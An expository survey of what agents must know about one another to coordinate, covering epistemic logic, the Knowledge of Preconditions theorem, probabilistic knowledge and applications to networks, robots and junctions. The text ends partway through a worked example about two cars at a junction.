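# What agents must know about one another to carry out a joint task

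## How to describe what a team knows

A joint task is one whose success depends on the actions of several agents. An agent is anything that selects actions, such as a person, a robot, a processor in a network or a computer program. Each agent acts on the information it has, which is usually partial, so success also depends on what each agent knows about the world and about the other agents. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied what agents must know about one another for a joint task to be achievable, mainly in epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge), distributed computing (the study of computers that cooperate over a network) and game theory (the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide).

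Agents often need to know about one another as well as about the world. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the 1995 textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, gives the example of a society in which every driver knows that red means stop and green means go. A driver will not feel safe at a green light unless she also knows that the other drivers know the rules and follow them, because otherwise one of them might run a red light.

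To work out what knowledge a task requires, we need a definition of knowledge that applies to both people and machines. The standard definition in distributed computing comes from the runs-and-systems model, which describes a group of agents by all the histories the group could have. Here, a task is a specification of which actions the agents may or must take, who takes them, when, and under what conditions. A protocol is a rule that determines what each agent does based on the information it has.

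### Two coins and four possibilities

Two coins lie on a table. Ann sees only coin 1, and Ben sees only coin 2. The task is for Ann to ring a bell if and only if both coins show heads.

An agent's local state is the information available to it when it chooses an action. At the start, Ann's local state is either "coin 1 shows heads" or "coin 1 shows tails", and Ben's is the equivalent for coin 2. A global state describes everything relevant at one instant. It consists of both agents' local states and the state of the environment, which covers whatever the local states leave out, such as a message on its way. A run is one complete possible history, represented by a function r that assigns a global state r(t) to each time t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The system is the set of all possible runs. A point is a pair (r, t), meaning time t in run r, and facts are true or false at points.

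If Ann and Ben cannot communicate, and both can read the same clock, the system has four runs, one for each combination of heads and tails: HH, HT, TH and TT, with coin 1 first. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. Ann cannot distinguish HH from HT, or TH from TT. Ben cannot distinguish HH from TH, or HT from TT.

Moses (2016) uses this relation to define what an agent knows in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. An agent knows a fact at a point if the fact holds at every point of the system where the agent's local state is the same. In symbols, with Ann as agent 1 and r₁(t) as her local state, K₁φ ("Ann knows φ") holds at (r, t) exactly when φ holds at every point (r′, t′) for which r′₁(t′) = r₁(t). The actual point (r, t) is one of these points, so whatever an agent knows is true.

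When the coins lie HH, Ann knows that coin 1 shows heads. She does not know that coin 2 does, because her local state would be the same at HT. Without communication, any protocol must therefore give her the same action at HH and HT. She will either ring when she must not or stay silent when she must ring, so no such protocol can carry out the task.

### Knowledge as an outside description

The definition doesn't require Ann to reason. An observer who has the full list of runs ascribes the knowledge to her by checking which points share her local state, and can do the same for a mindless component. Moses applies the definition to a bed lamp. A switch in the OFF position "knows" that the lamp is dark, because the lamp is dark at every point where the switch is off. A switch in the ON position "knows" that the lamp is lit only if no possible run of the system contains a burnt-out bulb.

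This use of the word differs from an older one in artificial intelligence. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, described the prevailing view that a machine knows a fact only if its state encodes the fact as a sentence, or encodes other sentences from which that sentence can be logically derived. Rosenschein instead analysed knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its surroundings over time. The runs-and-systems definition is also relational, so it can apply to a ten-line program.

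The observer must decide what goes into an agent's local state. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, compare several choices. If the local state holds the agent's complete history, the agent never forgets. If it holds only the current contents of the agent's memory, two different histories can lead to the same state, and the agent then no longer knows which one occurred.

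An agent's knowledge also depends on runs that could have happened but did not. In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1, and it reaches him at time 2. If the channel can lose or delay messages, Alice does not know at time 2 that the message has arrived, because in another possible run that looks the same to her, it has not. If every message instead arrives after exactly one time step, she knows at time 2 that Bob has it, even though the events in the run are the same and she has received nothing from him.

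An agent's knowledge depends on the protocol as well as the channel. Suppose Ben sends Ann a signal at time 0 if coin 2 shows heads, and nothing if it shows tails, over a channel that always delivers within one step. If no signal has reached Ann by time 1, she knows that the coin shows tails. If Ben instead signals only for tails, she knows from the same silence that the coin shows heads. If the channel can lose signals, silence leaves both possibilities open under either rule. Ann observes the same thing in all these cases, but her knowledge differs because the set of possible runs differs.

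### What the pair knows together

The coins also help distinguish several meanings of "the team knows". Everyone knows φ, written Eφ, if each member knows φ. Nested knowledge is knowledge about knowledge, such as K₁K₂φ, "Ann knows that Ben knows φ". Common knowledge, Cφ, holds if everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. Distributed knowledge, Dφ, holds if φ would follow from all the members' information pooled together. This means that φ is true at every point that no member can distinguish from the actual one.

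When both coins show heads and nobody has communicated, the results are as follows.

| Fact | Ann knows | Ben knows | Ann knows that Ben knows | Common knowledge | Distributed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin 1 shows heads | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| At least one coin shows heads | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Both coins show heads | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Ann knows how coin 1 lies | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

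In the entries for "at least one coin shows heads", everyone knows the fact because Ann and Ben each see heads. But Ann does not know that Ben knows it, because she considers HT possible. At HT, Ben would see tails and would therefore consider TT possible, where the fact is false.

Halpern and Moses turn this kind of argument into a general method. They draw each point as a dot and join two dots with a line labelled with an agent's name if that agent cannot distinguish them. Everyone knows φ if φ holds at every dot within one step of the actual one. Everyone knows that everyone knows φ, written E²φ, if φ holds at every dot within two steps, and φ is common knowledge if it holds at every dot reachable in any number of steps. In the coin system the four dots form a square, so every dot is within two steps of the actual one, and only facts that hold at all four are common knowledge. One such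 fact is that Ann can see coin 1.

On the square, E² and common knowledge coincide, so the endless definition reduces to two repetitions of "everyone knows". *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) reports the general version, which Michael Fischer and Neil Immerman proved. When each agent has finitely many possible local states, common knowledge is equivalent to some finite number of repetitions of "everyone knows".

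Communication changes the drawing. Suppose both coins show heads, and a third person, who always announces when there is at least one head, tells Ann and Ben together that at least one coin shows heads. Each of them already knew that, but the announcement cuts TT off from the other three dots and makes the fact common knowledge. The third person now asks both at once whether they know how the other's coin lies, and both truthfully answer no. Ann can then conclude that coin 2 shows heads, because if Ben had seen tails, he would have inferred from the announcement that coin 1 shows heads and answered yes. She can ring the bell. Without the announcement, both would have answered no in all four cases, so they would have learned nothing from the answers. They would also have learned nothing from the answers if the third person had whispered the fact to each of them separately, with neither aware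 of the other whisper.

This is the smallest interesting case of the muddy children puzzle, in which children see mud on one another's foreheads but not on their own, and a father announces that at least one forehead is muddy. Halpern and Moses show that with k muddy children, "everyone knows that at least one forehead is muddy" holds to k − 1 levels of "everyone knows" before the father speaks. The muddy children need k levels to work out that they are muddy. So for each level, there is a task for which that level is enough and the level below is not. But if all the processors in a machine read one common memory and know only what its contents imply, the levels from distributed knowledge to common knowledge are all the same.

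### Where the definitions come from

Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book-length treatment of the logic of knowledge, and it dealt mainly with what a single agent knows. David Lewis considered groups in *Convention* (1969), arguing that a rule such as stopping at red is a convention only if it is common knowledge among the people who follow it. His analysis dealt with reasons to believe, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), he later regretted the term "common knowledge" because what a group commonly believes in this sense may be false. The encyclopedia credits a 1967 technical report by Morris Friedell with the first mathematical treatment of common knowledge.

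Economists mostly take their formal definition of common knowledge from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It groups the possible states of the world into cells, so that a person cannot tell apart the states within a cell. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the actual one by repeatedly moving between states that one person or the other cannot tell apart. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal. Mutual knowledge is too weak for this result. In a four-state example, one person assigns the event a probability of 1/2 and the other assigns it 1/3, even though each knows the other's number.

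Halpern and Moses applied these ideas to computer networks in a 1984 conference paper and a longer 1990 journal version. Fagin and colleagues trace the runs-and-systems framework to Halpern and Moses's work and to Rosenschein's. In this framework, agents can know (written K) only what is true, so common knowledge is always true, whereas in Lewis's account it need not be.

### Necessary and sufficient knowledge

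Moses calls a fact a necessary condition for an action in a system if the fact holds at every point where the agent performs the action. In any system where the pair fulfil the task, both coins showing heads is a necessary condition for Ann to ring the bell. The bell argument above shows that she must also know that both show heads, and this is an instance of a general rule about conditions for acting. Knowledge is necessary for a task if an agent has that knowledge whenever it acts, under every protocol that fulfils the task.

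Knowledge is sufficient for an action if the agent can act whenever it has that knowledge without violating the specification. In Ann's task, knowing that both coins show heads is both necessary and sufficient for ringing the bell. In a variant of the task, Ann and Ben must each ring a bell at the same instant, and only if both coins show heads. Each still needs to know that both coins show heads, but this is no longer sufficient, because each must also be sure that the other is ringing at that instant.

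A claim that agents must know something doesn't specify how they learn it. Ann can learn what she needs from Ben's signal, or from the public announcement followed by the two answers. The task determines what she must know before she rings, and the channel and protocol determine whether and how soon she can learn it. Brafman and Shoham (1995), in *Knowledge Considerations in Robotics and Distribution of Robotic Tasks*, make this distinction for robots, using "knowledge complexity" for tasks and "knowledge capability" for robots.

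Ann can also know different kinds of things about Ben. She may know his state, for instance that he is looking at heads. She may know something about his knowledge, for instance that he knows she has received his signal. Or she may know about his action, for instance that he is ringing now or rang a moment ago. These are all facts about points of the system, and the definition of K covers them directly.

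The model represents Ben's plan differently, as a protocol that helps determine which runs are possible. Whatever holds in every run is common knowledge, so if Ben follows the same protocol in every run, Ann knows it in the model. To represent Ann as unsure of his protocol, the modeller has to add runs in which Ben follows a different one. If Ann does not know whether Ben signals when coin 2 lands heads or when it lands tails, she learns nothing about the coin from his signal, even if she is certain that his goal is to help her ring correctly. If she does know his protocol, she can use the signal even if she has no idea why he sends it.

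In research on planning, Moore (1985) observed in *A formal theory of knowledge and action* that an agent with a plan must ask whether it has the information to carry the plan out, as well as whether the physical prerequisites hold. *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* divides the information requirement into knowing a recipe for the act and being able to identify the things the act involves. Grosz and Kraus (1996) argue that a collaborative plan is more than a set of individual plans, because it involves the intentions of several agents and their beliefs about one another. The basic runs-and-systems model has no separate place for intentions, so a modeller who needs them must write them into the local states.

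### Limits of the model

Agents in this model reason perfectly. Each knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience, and knows exactly what it does and does not know. If Ann's local state contains a thousand-digit number, she knows its prime factors, because the number has the same factors at every point where she has that local state. The textbook accepts this assumption for puzzles that stipulate perfect reasoning but rejects it as a general description of people or robots.

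Knowledge in this sense also requires a fact to be true in every possible run, however improbable. If a message has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being lost, Alice does not know that it arrived. This standard suits tasks that allow no failures. If Ann is allowed to ring wrongly once in a thousand times, a high probability is enough, and the analysis needs degrees of belief instead of K.

The definition also leaves out the computation an agent needs to work out what it knows. Halpern and Moses point out that it ascribes the same knowledge to a processor whatever its computing power, and that some applications need a definition that takes computing power into account. This matters little for impossibility results, because an action that is impossible for an agent with perfect memory and unlimited reasoning is also impossible for weaker agents. It matters more for sufficiency results, which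 establish only that the information has reached the agent. The designer must still make sure that the agent can recognise this in time to act.

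## Printing the largest number in a network

Ann needed to know one fact about one other agent before she could ring her bell. In a larger network, an agent may need to know a fact that depends on every other agent, including some it never hears from directly. Moses uses such a task to introduce the general rule about conditions for acting. Each agent starts with a natural number and can send messages to its neighbours. Agent 1 must print the largest number in the network and nothing else.

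Moses (2019), in *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination*, puts four agents in a line with the numbers 75, 100, 80 and 90. Agent 1 can't print its own number, 75, at the start because another agent may hold a larger one. Agent 2 then sends the message "my number is 100". Agent 1 now has the right answer in its memory, but it may not be able to print it yet. If Agent 2 reports its number before hearing from anyone, Agent 1 could receive the same message in a run where Agent 3 holds 150 instead of 80. Agent 1's local state is the same in both runs, and printing 100 would be wrong in the second, so it must wait in both.

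### Ruling out a larger number

The same message can be enough under a different protocol. Suppose the agents pass numbers along the line from the far end, each sending the larger of its own number and the one it received. Agent 4 sends 90, Agent 3 passes on 90 because it holds only 80, and Agent 2 sends 100. Agent 1 has received only one number, but it knows that 100 is the maximum because Agent 2 would have sent 150 if Agent 3 had held 150.

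Collecting all the numbers may not be enough. If Agent 1 doesn't know how many agents there are, it can receive 100, 80 and 90 and still not know whether a fifth agent has 150. It needs evidence that the line ends at Agent 4. Passing numbers from the far end provides this evidence if only an agent with no neighbour beyond it may start.

A limit on the possible numbers can make the protocol irrelevant. If no agent can hold more than 100, Agent 1 can print 100 as soon as it learns that some agent holds it. But the limit doesn't help in a run where the largest number is 99.

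If Agent 1 has a clock, it can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose every message takes one tick and all agents start at time 0. Each agent sends its own number towards Agent 1, and later forwards a number only if it is larger than any it has already sent. Agent 1 receives 100 at time 1 and nothing more. If Agent 3 held 150, that number would have arrived at time 2, and if Agent 4 held it, it would have arrived at time 3. If Agent 1 knows that the network's diameter is 3, meaning that no two agents are more than three links apart, it knows at time 3 that the maximum is 100. Passing numbers from the far end would take just as long, since "100" would then arrive at time 3.

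This use of silence relies on agents not failing. If Agent 2 can crash after sending its number, Agent 1 can conclude from silence only that there is no larger number or that some agent has failed. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) gives a condition under which silence is still conclusive. Suppose at most f agents can crash, and each of f + 1 agents would send a message if a certain fact were false. If none of them sends one, the fact is true, because at least one of the silent agents must be working. Agent 1 can't use this rule in the line because it has only one neighbour.

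Where the rule does apply, it can save a lot of communication. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) describes a network in which a source uses three intermediaries to inform a receiver that the source's bit is 1. The links to the receiver have a high cost, and at most two crashes can occur. If nothing fails, the source sends two messages and all three intermediaries stay silent, for a total cost of 2, compared with 1001 for an ordinary chain of messages. In exchange, other runs can cost as much as 3003.

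In an asynchronous network, messages can take any amount of time, so a missing message may simply be late. Nataf and Moses (2026) show in *Communication Requirements for Linearizable Registers* that everything outside the chains of messages leading to a given moment in an agent's history could have happened later, by any amount, without any agent noticing. If there is no limit on the numbers, Agent 1 therefore needs a chain of messages from every other agent before it can print. Passing numbers from the far end creates all these chains with three messages.

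### The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem

These settings require different protocols, but in all of them Agent 1 must know that 100 is the maximum before it prints 100. Moses derives this from a theorem, the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, which applies to conscious actions. An action is conscious for an agent if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it. The term does not imply awareness. If an agent follows a deterministic protocol and can move at every time step, all its actions are conscious.

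The theorem is that if α is a conscious action for agent i in a system R, and ψ is a necessary condition for α in R, then Kᵢψ is also a necessary condition for α in R. In other words, if a fact must hold whenever the agent performs α, the agent must also know that fact at that time.

To prove it, take any point (r, t) where i performs α, and any point (r′, t′) that i cannot distinguish from it. Agent i has the same local state at both points. Since α is conscious, i also performs α at (r′, t′), so ψ holds there. Thus ψ holds at every point that i cannot distinguish from (r, t), so by the definition of knowledge, i knows ψ at (r, t).

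In the maximum task, α is printing 100, and ψ is the fact that 100 is the largest number. If Agent 1 printed 100 after receiving Agent 2's early report, it would also print 100 in the run where Agent 3 holds 150, and the protocol would be incorrect.

The theorem makes no assumptions about timing or the shape of the network, and it applies whether agents exchange messages or share a memory.

### The cash machine and the solvent customer

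Moses's second example is a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses to pay her. The bank's rule is about Alice's account and doesn't mention what the machine knows. But while the connection is down, the machine's local state is the same whether or not Alice is solvent, so if it paid her, it would also pay in the run where she has no money. The refusal therefore follows from the rule and isn't a programming error. To serve Alice during the outage, the bank must get the information to the machine some other way or relax the rule.

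*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a related standard for AI agents that use language models to carry out instructions. An instruction to cancel the reservation under a certain name presupposes that there is exactly one such reservation. The agent's evidence is the set of environment states that could have produced what it observed, much like the set of indistinguishable points in the definition of K. If a search finds two matching reservations, the evidence contradicts the presupposition, and the agent should not just pick one. It may cancel once it has seen that only one reservation fits, or once the user has said which one they mean.

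The standard also lets the agent cancel if it discloses its doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. The theorem requires more than this when a specification forbids ever cancelling the wrong reservation. This exception makes sense only if the user can accept a mistake that is disclosed and reversible.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't guarantee that knowing a necessary condition for an action is enough to act. In the maximum task it is enough, because the specification places no other restriction on printing. But a cash machine that knows Alice is solvent must not pay her if she hasn't asked for money. Moses also considers a variant in which Agent 4 must print the maximum too, but not before Agent 1 does. Agent 4 then needs to know about Agent 1's action as well as the numbers. Moses uses conditions like this to show that ordered actions require nested knowledge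 and simultaneous actions require common knowledge. Related work applies the theorem to consensus, where agents must agree on a value despite failures.

The theorem also doesn't show how an agent can obtain the knowledge, or how to detect that an agent has it. A knowledge-based program is one whose tests depend on what an agent knows. For the maximum task, we can write the program "if you know that the maximum is c, print c". This is correct in every setting above, but to run it we must replace the test with one that the agent can carry out. When numbers come from the far end, the test can be whether Agent 2's message has arrived. In the network with a clock, it can be whether the time is 3.

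Software can help with this step. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) uses MCK, a tool that checks whether statements about knowledge and time hold in a model of a protocol and its environment. The model typically has finitely many states. An extension of MCK can also generate protocols from knowledge-based programs.

The assumption that actions are conscious matters too. Suppose an agent chooses at random between printing and staying silent. "The agent is printing" is trivially a necessary condition for printing, but the agent does not know that it is printing, because its local state is the same in the run where the random choice goes the other way. Asynchronous networks have a similar problem, because an agent doesn't control when it gets to move. It can therefore have the same local state at two points but act at only one of them.

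Moses notes that variants of the theorem cover asynchronous systems and nondeterministic protocols, and the maximum task suggests why. Suppose Agent 1 might print 100 in some local state, and the same local state occurs in a run where the maximum is 150. If the timing or random choice that leads to printing is possible there too, Agent 1 will print the wrong number in some run. Under a correct protocol, Agent 1 must therefore still wait until it knows the maximum.

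Sometimes the theorem applies but agents can never get the knowledge it requires. Byzantine agents may deviate from their protocol in any way, for example by sending false messages. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) studies asynchronous systems in which faulty agents can also perceive events that never happened. If even one agent may be faulty in this way, an agent can never know that an event really occurred, or that it is itself working correctly, because all its observations might be false, like those of a brain in a vat. It can therefore never act under a specification that allows it to act only after a real event.

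A weaker requirement avoids this paralysis. The agent need only know that, if it is working correctly, the event occurred. When at most f agents can be faulty, it is enough to hear the same report directly from f + 1 other agents, because at least one of them must be honest. *Communication Modalities* (2024) uses a separate logical operator, called hope, to represent exactly what a recipient learns from a message whose sender may be faulty.

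### When a high probability is enough

Many specifications tolerate occasional errors. Courts, for example, require only proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the law allowed no innocent person to go to prison, a judge would have to know that the defendant was guilty. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) extends the theorem to requirements of the form "when agent i performs α, the fact φ must hold with probability at least p".

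They define an agent's degree of belief in φ, written βᵢ(φ), as the probability of φ given the agent's local state. Their main theorem is that, under conditions described below, the agent's average belief when it acts equals the probability that the fact holds when it acts:

Pr(φ holds when i performs α) = average of βᵢ(φ) when i performs α

The proof takes the runs in which the agent acts and groups them by the agent's local state when it acts. Within each group, the agent's belief in φ is the proportion of runs in which φ holds, weighted by their probability. Averaging these beliefs over the groups gives the overall proportion.

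In an example from Zamir and Moses, Alice and Bob should fire at the same time if Alice gets a signal to go. She sends Bob two messages, and the channel loses each message with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Bob fires if he receives at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. He also sends Alice a "yes" or "no" saying whether he will fire, and the channel loses this reply with probability 0.1. Alice fires regardless of what she hears.

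| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Her average belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is the probability that Bob fires when she does. The specification requires only 0.95, so the protocol is correct even though Alice occasionally fires when she is certain that Bob will not. If she did not fire after a "no", the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise to 0.99 / 0.991, or about 0.99899.

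The theorem also limits how often an agent can act on weak beliefs. If the fact must hold with probability 0.99, then with probability at least 0.9 the agent's belief when it acts is at least 0.9. This is because its belief falls short of 1 by at most 0.01 on average, and a shortfall of more than 0.1 in over a tenth of cases would raise the average above 0.01. In general, if the required probability is 1 − δε, the agent's belief is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ; in this example, δ and ε are both 0.1. Alice's belief is at least 0.9 with probability 0.991, which is above the required minimum of 0.9.

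But the agent's belief may rarely reach the required probability. Zamir and Moses construct a system in which an agent always acts and, with suitable parameters, the fact holds with probability 0.99, which meets a requirement of 0.99. In 1% of runs, the agent receives a message that makes it certain of the fact. In the other 99%, its belief is 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.9899, which is slightly below the requirement.

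The same reasoning can help Alice at the cash machine. Suppose 95% of customers who ask for money are solvent, and the machine is offline for 10% of requests, regardless of who is asking. It pays only solvent customers when online but everyone when offline, so it pays out on 95.5% of requests. Solvent customers make 95% of requests and are always paid, so they receive about 99.5% of payments. A bank that required 99% of payments to go to solvent customers could let the machine pay Alice during an outage, although the machine's belief that she is solvent is then only 0.95.

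The equality requires a finite system in which agents know the time and every uncertain event has a probability. If nobody has specified how likely Alice is to get the signal, Bob has no well-defined degree of belief about whether she will fire. The agent must also perform the action at most once in each run, which the modeller can arrange by treating repeated actions as different ones. Given the agent's local state, whether the fact holds must also be independent of whether the agent acts. This condition fails for the fact "the agent is printing" when the agent chooses at random whether to print. The fact is certain to hold when the agent prints, but if the two options are equally likely, the agent's belief beforehand is only 1/2. Independence always holds if the action is conscious or if the fact depends only on what has happened so far.

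If the required probability is 1, the average belief must be 1. Since no belief can exceed 1, the agent must be certain every time it acts. Every run in these systems has positive probability, so certainty is the same as knowledge, and the result agrees with the original theorem.

In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) study agents who have R rounds of messages in which to settle on 0 or 1. The agents must choose 0 if any of them started with 0, and 1 if all started with 1 and every message arrives. An adversary chooses the starting values and which messages get lost, so only the agents' own random choices have probabilities.

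In an algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch, one agent draws a random number k between 1 and R, the number of rounds, and includes it in its messages. An agent chooses 1 only if it has learned k and has k levels of knowledge that everyone started with 1. For k = 1 it must know this, for k = 2 it must know that everyone knows it, and so on. The agents can disagree for only one value of k, so the probability of disagreement is at most 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no protocol can guarantee a lower probability, improving on the earlier bound of 1/(R + 1). Limiting the risk of disagreement to 1% therefore takes 100 rounds.

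## Robots and vehicles that act on what they know

In the maximum task, we could write "if you know that the maximum is c, print c" and then look for a test that Agent 1 could carry out. The choice of test did not affect what Agent 1 knew, because printing changed nothing in the network. But the positions a moving robot can reach depend on when it stops, so the choice of test can change what the robot knows.

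In an example simplified from the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, a robot starts at position 0 on a track and moves one unit to the right at each step until it stops for good. It must stop in the goal region, which consists of positions 2, 3 and 4. Its sensor reports its position with an error of at most 1, so at position 3 it may read 2, 3 or 4. The robot has no clock and doesn't remember earlier readings, so its local state is its current reading. Its knowledge-based program is "if you know that you are in the goal region, stop".

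A robot can read 3 only at positions 2, 3 and 4, so one that stops when it reads exactly 3 never stops outside the goal. But it may read 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4, and then it runs past the goal. A robot that stops at the first reading of 3 or more always stops within the goal, because it can't get such a reading before position 2 and must get one by position 4.

The two rules also give the robot different knowledge:

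| Reading | Possible positions under "stop at exactly 3" | Possible positions under "stop at 3 or more" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

Under the first rule, a robot that reads 4 doesn't know that it is in the goal, because it may already have passed through. Under the second, no run goes beyond position 4, so a robot that reads 4 knows that it is in the goal.

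A program implements a knowledge-based program if, in the system that the program itself generates, its tests are true exactly when the agent has the required knowledge. By this definition, both rules implement "if you know that you are in the goal region, stop", although only one always makes the robot stop.

### What a task demands and what a robot can know

In *Towards knowledge-level analysis of motion planning* (1993), Brafman, Latombe and Shoham posed the general problem of finding a stopping condition that is sound and complete for a given start and goal. A sound condition stops the robot only in the goal, and a complete one never lets it run past the goal. The condition "exactly 3" is sound but not complete, while "3 or more" is both. In *Knowledge as a tool in motion planning under uncertainty* (1994), they and Moses used a logic of time and knowledge to state when such conditions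 exist.

If the sensor on the track could err by 2, no such condition would exist for our robot. The robot could read 3 at position 1, so it must not stop on that reading. But it could also read 3 at positions 2, 3 and 4, and it would then pass through the goal without stopping.

In the track task, the robot must at some moment know that it is in the goal, because stopping is a conscious action and being in the goal is a necessary condition for it. Brafman and Shoham call this requirement the task's knowledge complexity. A robot with an error of at most 1 has what they call the knowledge capability for the task, because it can get this knowledge from its current reading, but a robot with an error of 2 doesn't.

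Brafman, Halpern and Shoham (1998), in *On the knowledge requirements of tasks*, extended the runs-and-systems framework with tools for analysing such requirements, and applied them to robotics. Their motivation was sensor design, because a designer who understands what information a task requires can choose more suitable sensors or make better use of the information the robot already has. The designer of the track robot, for example, could replace the poor sensor or let the robot count its steps. The robot moves exactly one unit per step, so if it can count to 2 it doesn't need a sensor.

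For tasks that tolerate some failures, we also need to know how much a sensor helps. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) defines a measure of the task-relevant information a sensor provides, to try to establish how well any robot with that sensor could perform the task.

### Dividing a task among robots

Brafman and Shoham used their two notions to automate the distribution of a task among robots. In *Knowledge considerations in robotics* (1996), they also applied these notions to searching a maze, a problem that Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen had studied in 1978.

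The track example shows why such a division needs care. Suppose that the moving robot has no sensor and can't count. A second robot, the watcher, stands beside the track and reads the first one's position with an error of at most 1. It can send a stop signal, which takes one step to arrive. If the watcher waits for a reading of 3 or more, the moving robot may be at position 4 by then, and would be at 5 when the signal arrives. The watcher should instead signal at the first reading of 2 or more. The moving robot is then at position 1, 2 or 3, and will be at 2, 3 or 4 when it receives the signal.

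The watcher therefore needs to know where the moving robot will be one step later, but doesn't need to know that it is in the goal now. When the signal arrives, the moving robot learns that it is in the goal, but not its exact position.

If the signal can take either one or two steps to arrive, no rule based on the watcher's latest reading works. The watcher would have to signal when the moving robot is at position 1 or 2, but its sensor can read 1 when the robot is at 0, 1 or 2. If the watcher signals when it reads 1, the robot may still be at 0 and stop at 1. If it doesn't, the robot may reach 3 before the watcher signals, and stop at 5. The same sensor is good enough when it is mounted on the moving robot, so the pair's knowledge capability depends on the channel as well as the sensor.

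### Trading sensors for memory and messages

Bruce Donald's theory of information invariants starts from the resources a robot team uses. In *Information Invariants for Distributed Manipulation*, Donald, Jennings and Rus (1997) list the robots' memory, sensors and computation, the number of robots, the communication between them, and the changes they make to their surroundings to record information. They also include the information that comes from the physics of the task. The aim is to find out how much of one resource can replace another, as when the track robot's counter replaced its sensor.

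To make such comparisons exact, they ask whether a designer can build one sensing system from the parts of another, with a little rewiring. The location of each part matters as much as its connections. If the designer moves two parts from one robot onto two separate robots, the team will often need a new communication link, as it did when we moved the sensor off the track robot.

Donald and colleagues applied this to two mobile robots, Tommy and Lily, which pushed boxes that were several robot diameters wide and had up to twice the mass of one robot. The researchers started with a protocol that had global coordination and control, replaced it with separate programs that exchanged local messages, and then removed the messages. In the last version, both robots ran the same program and shared no clock. Each could still get information about the other by sensing how the other's pushing changed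 the environment.

A designer can use knowledge complexity to work out what information a robot must have when it acts, whatever its hardware, and information invariants to compare ways of supplying that information. Donald and colleagues described their theory of information invariants as still biased towards sensing, and were exploring how generally the physics of a task can replace messages.

Sometimes an agent needs neither messages from the other agent nor a way to sense it. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* (2016), by Xiaowei Huang and Ron van der Meyden, describes two robots on one track. Robot A approaches from the left and halts as soon as it knows it is in a goal region, which begins at position 2. Robot B approaches from the right and moves only if it knows that the next step won't cause a collision. If their sensors are exact, A halts at 2, so B can keep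 moving while its sensor reads 4 or more, and it ends at 3.

If both sensors can err by 1, A may halt anywhere from 2 to 4, so B must not enter position 4. B can safely take another step only from position 6 or beyond, and it knows that it is there only if its sensor reads at least 7. It therefore halts somewhere from 5 to 7. B never detects A, but it knows A's program and can work out which positions to avoid. B must leave more room if A's sensor is less accurate.

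### Crossing a junction without traffic lights

Vehicles at a junction can't rely on one another's programs alone, because they don't know in advance which vehicles will arrive or where each is going. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) studies vehicles that settle the right of way among themselves by radio. The vehicles queue in incoming lanes, and in each round the vehicle at the front of a lane either goes or waits. A list specifies which pairs of moves are compatible.

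A protocol must meet three conditions. Validity means that a vehicle goes only from the front of its lane. Safety means that two vehicles go in the same round only if their moves are compatible. Liveness means that every vehicle that reaches the front eventually goes.

The design starts with a policy for an observer who sees everything. Given the full history of arrivals and radio failures, the policy specifies which moves to permit in the next round. A traffic light is a simple policy that depends only on the time. A more complicated one gives priority to lanes with an ambulance.

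No vehicle sees the full history, so each one follows the knowledge-based program "if you know that you are at the front and that the policy permits your move, go; otherwise wait". This is safe because whatever a vehicle knows is true. If two vehicles go, the policy must have permitted both moves, and it never permits conflicting moves together. For liveness, the policy must also keep giving every move another turn, and the vehicles must know when their turns come. With the ambulance policy, a vehicle that can't tell whether an ambulance is waiting may never know that the policy permits its move.

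Alpturer and colleagues prove that every protocol satisfying validity and safety implements such a program for some policy, so designers can work this way without ruling out any of those protocols. But the program can make vehicles wait unnecessarily, for example at a red light when the other road is empty. A second program lets vehicles depart from the policy when they know that this is safe. It ranks the lanes by priority, and the ranking can change from round to round. A vehicle without permission may go if it knows that its move is compatible with the moves of all permitted vehicles that are going and all vehicles going from higher-priority lanes.

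### Two cars on a collision course

Consider a junction with one southbound and one eastbound lane, where cars drive on the right. The eastbound car wants to go straight on. A southbound car either goes straight on, which would cause a collision, or turns right, which keeps it clear of the eastbound car. For simplicity, suppose the policy permits nothing, so everything depends on the priority order. The southbound lane has priority in even rounds and the eastbound lane in odd rounds.

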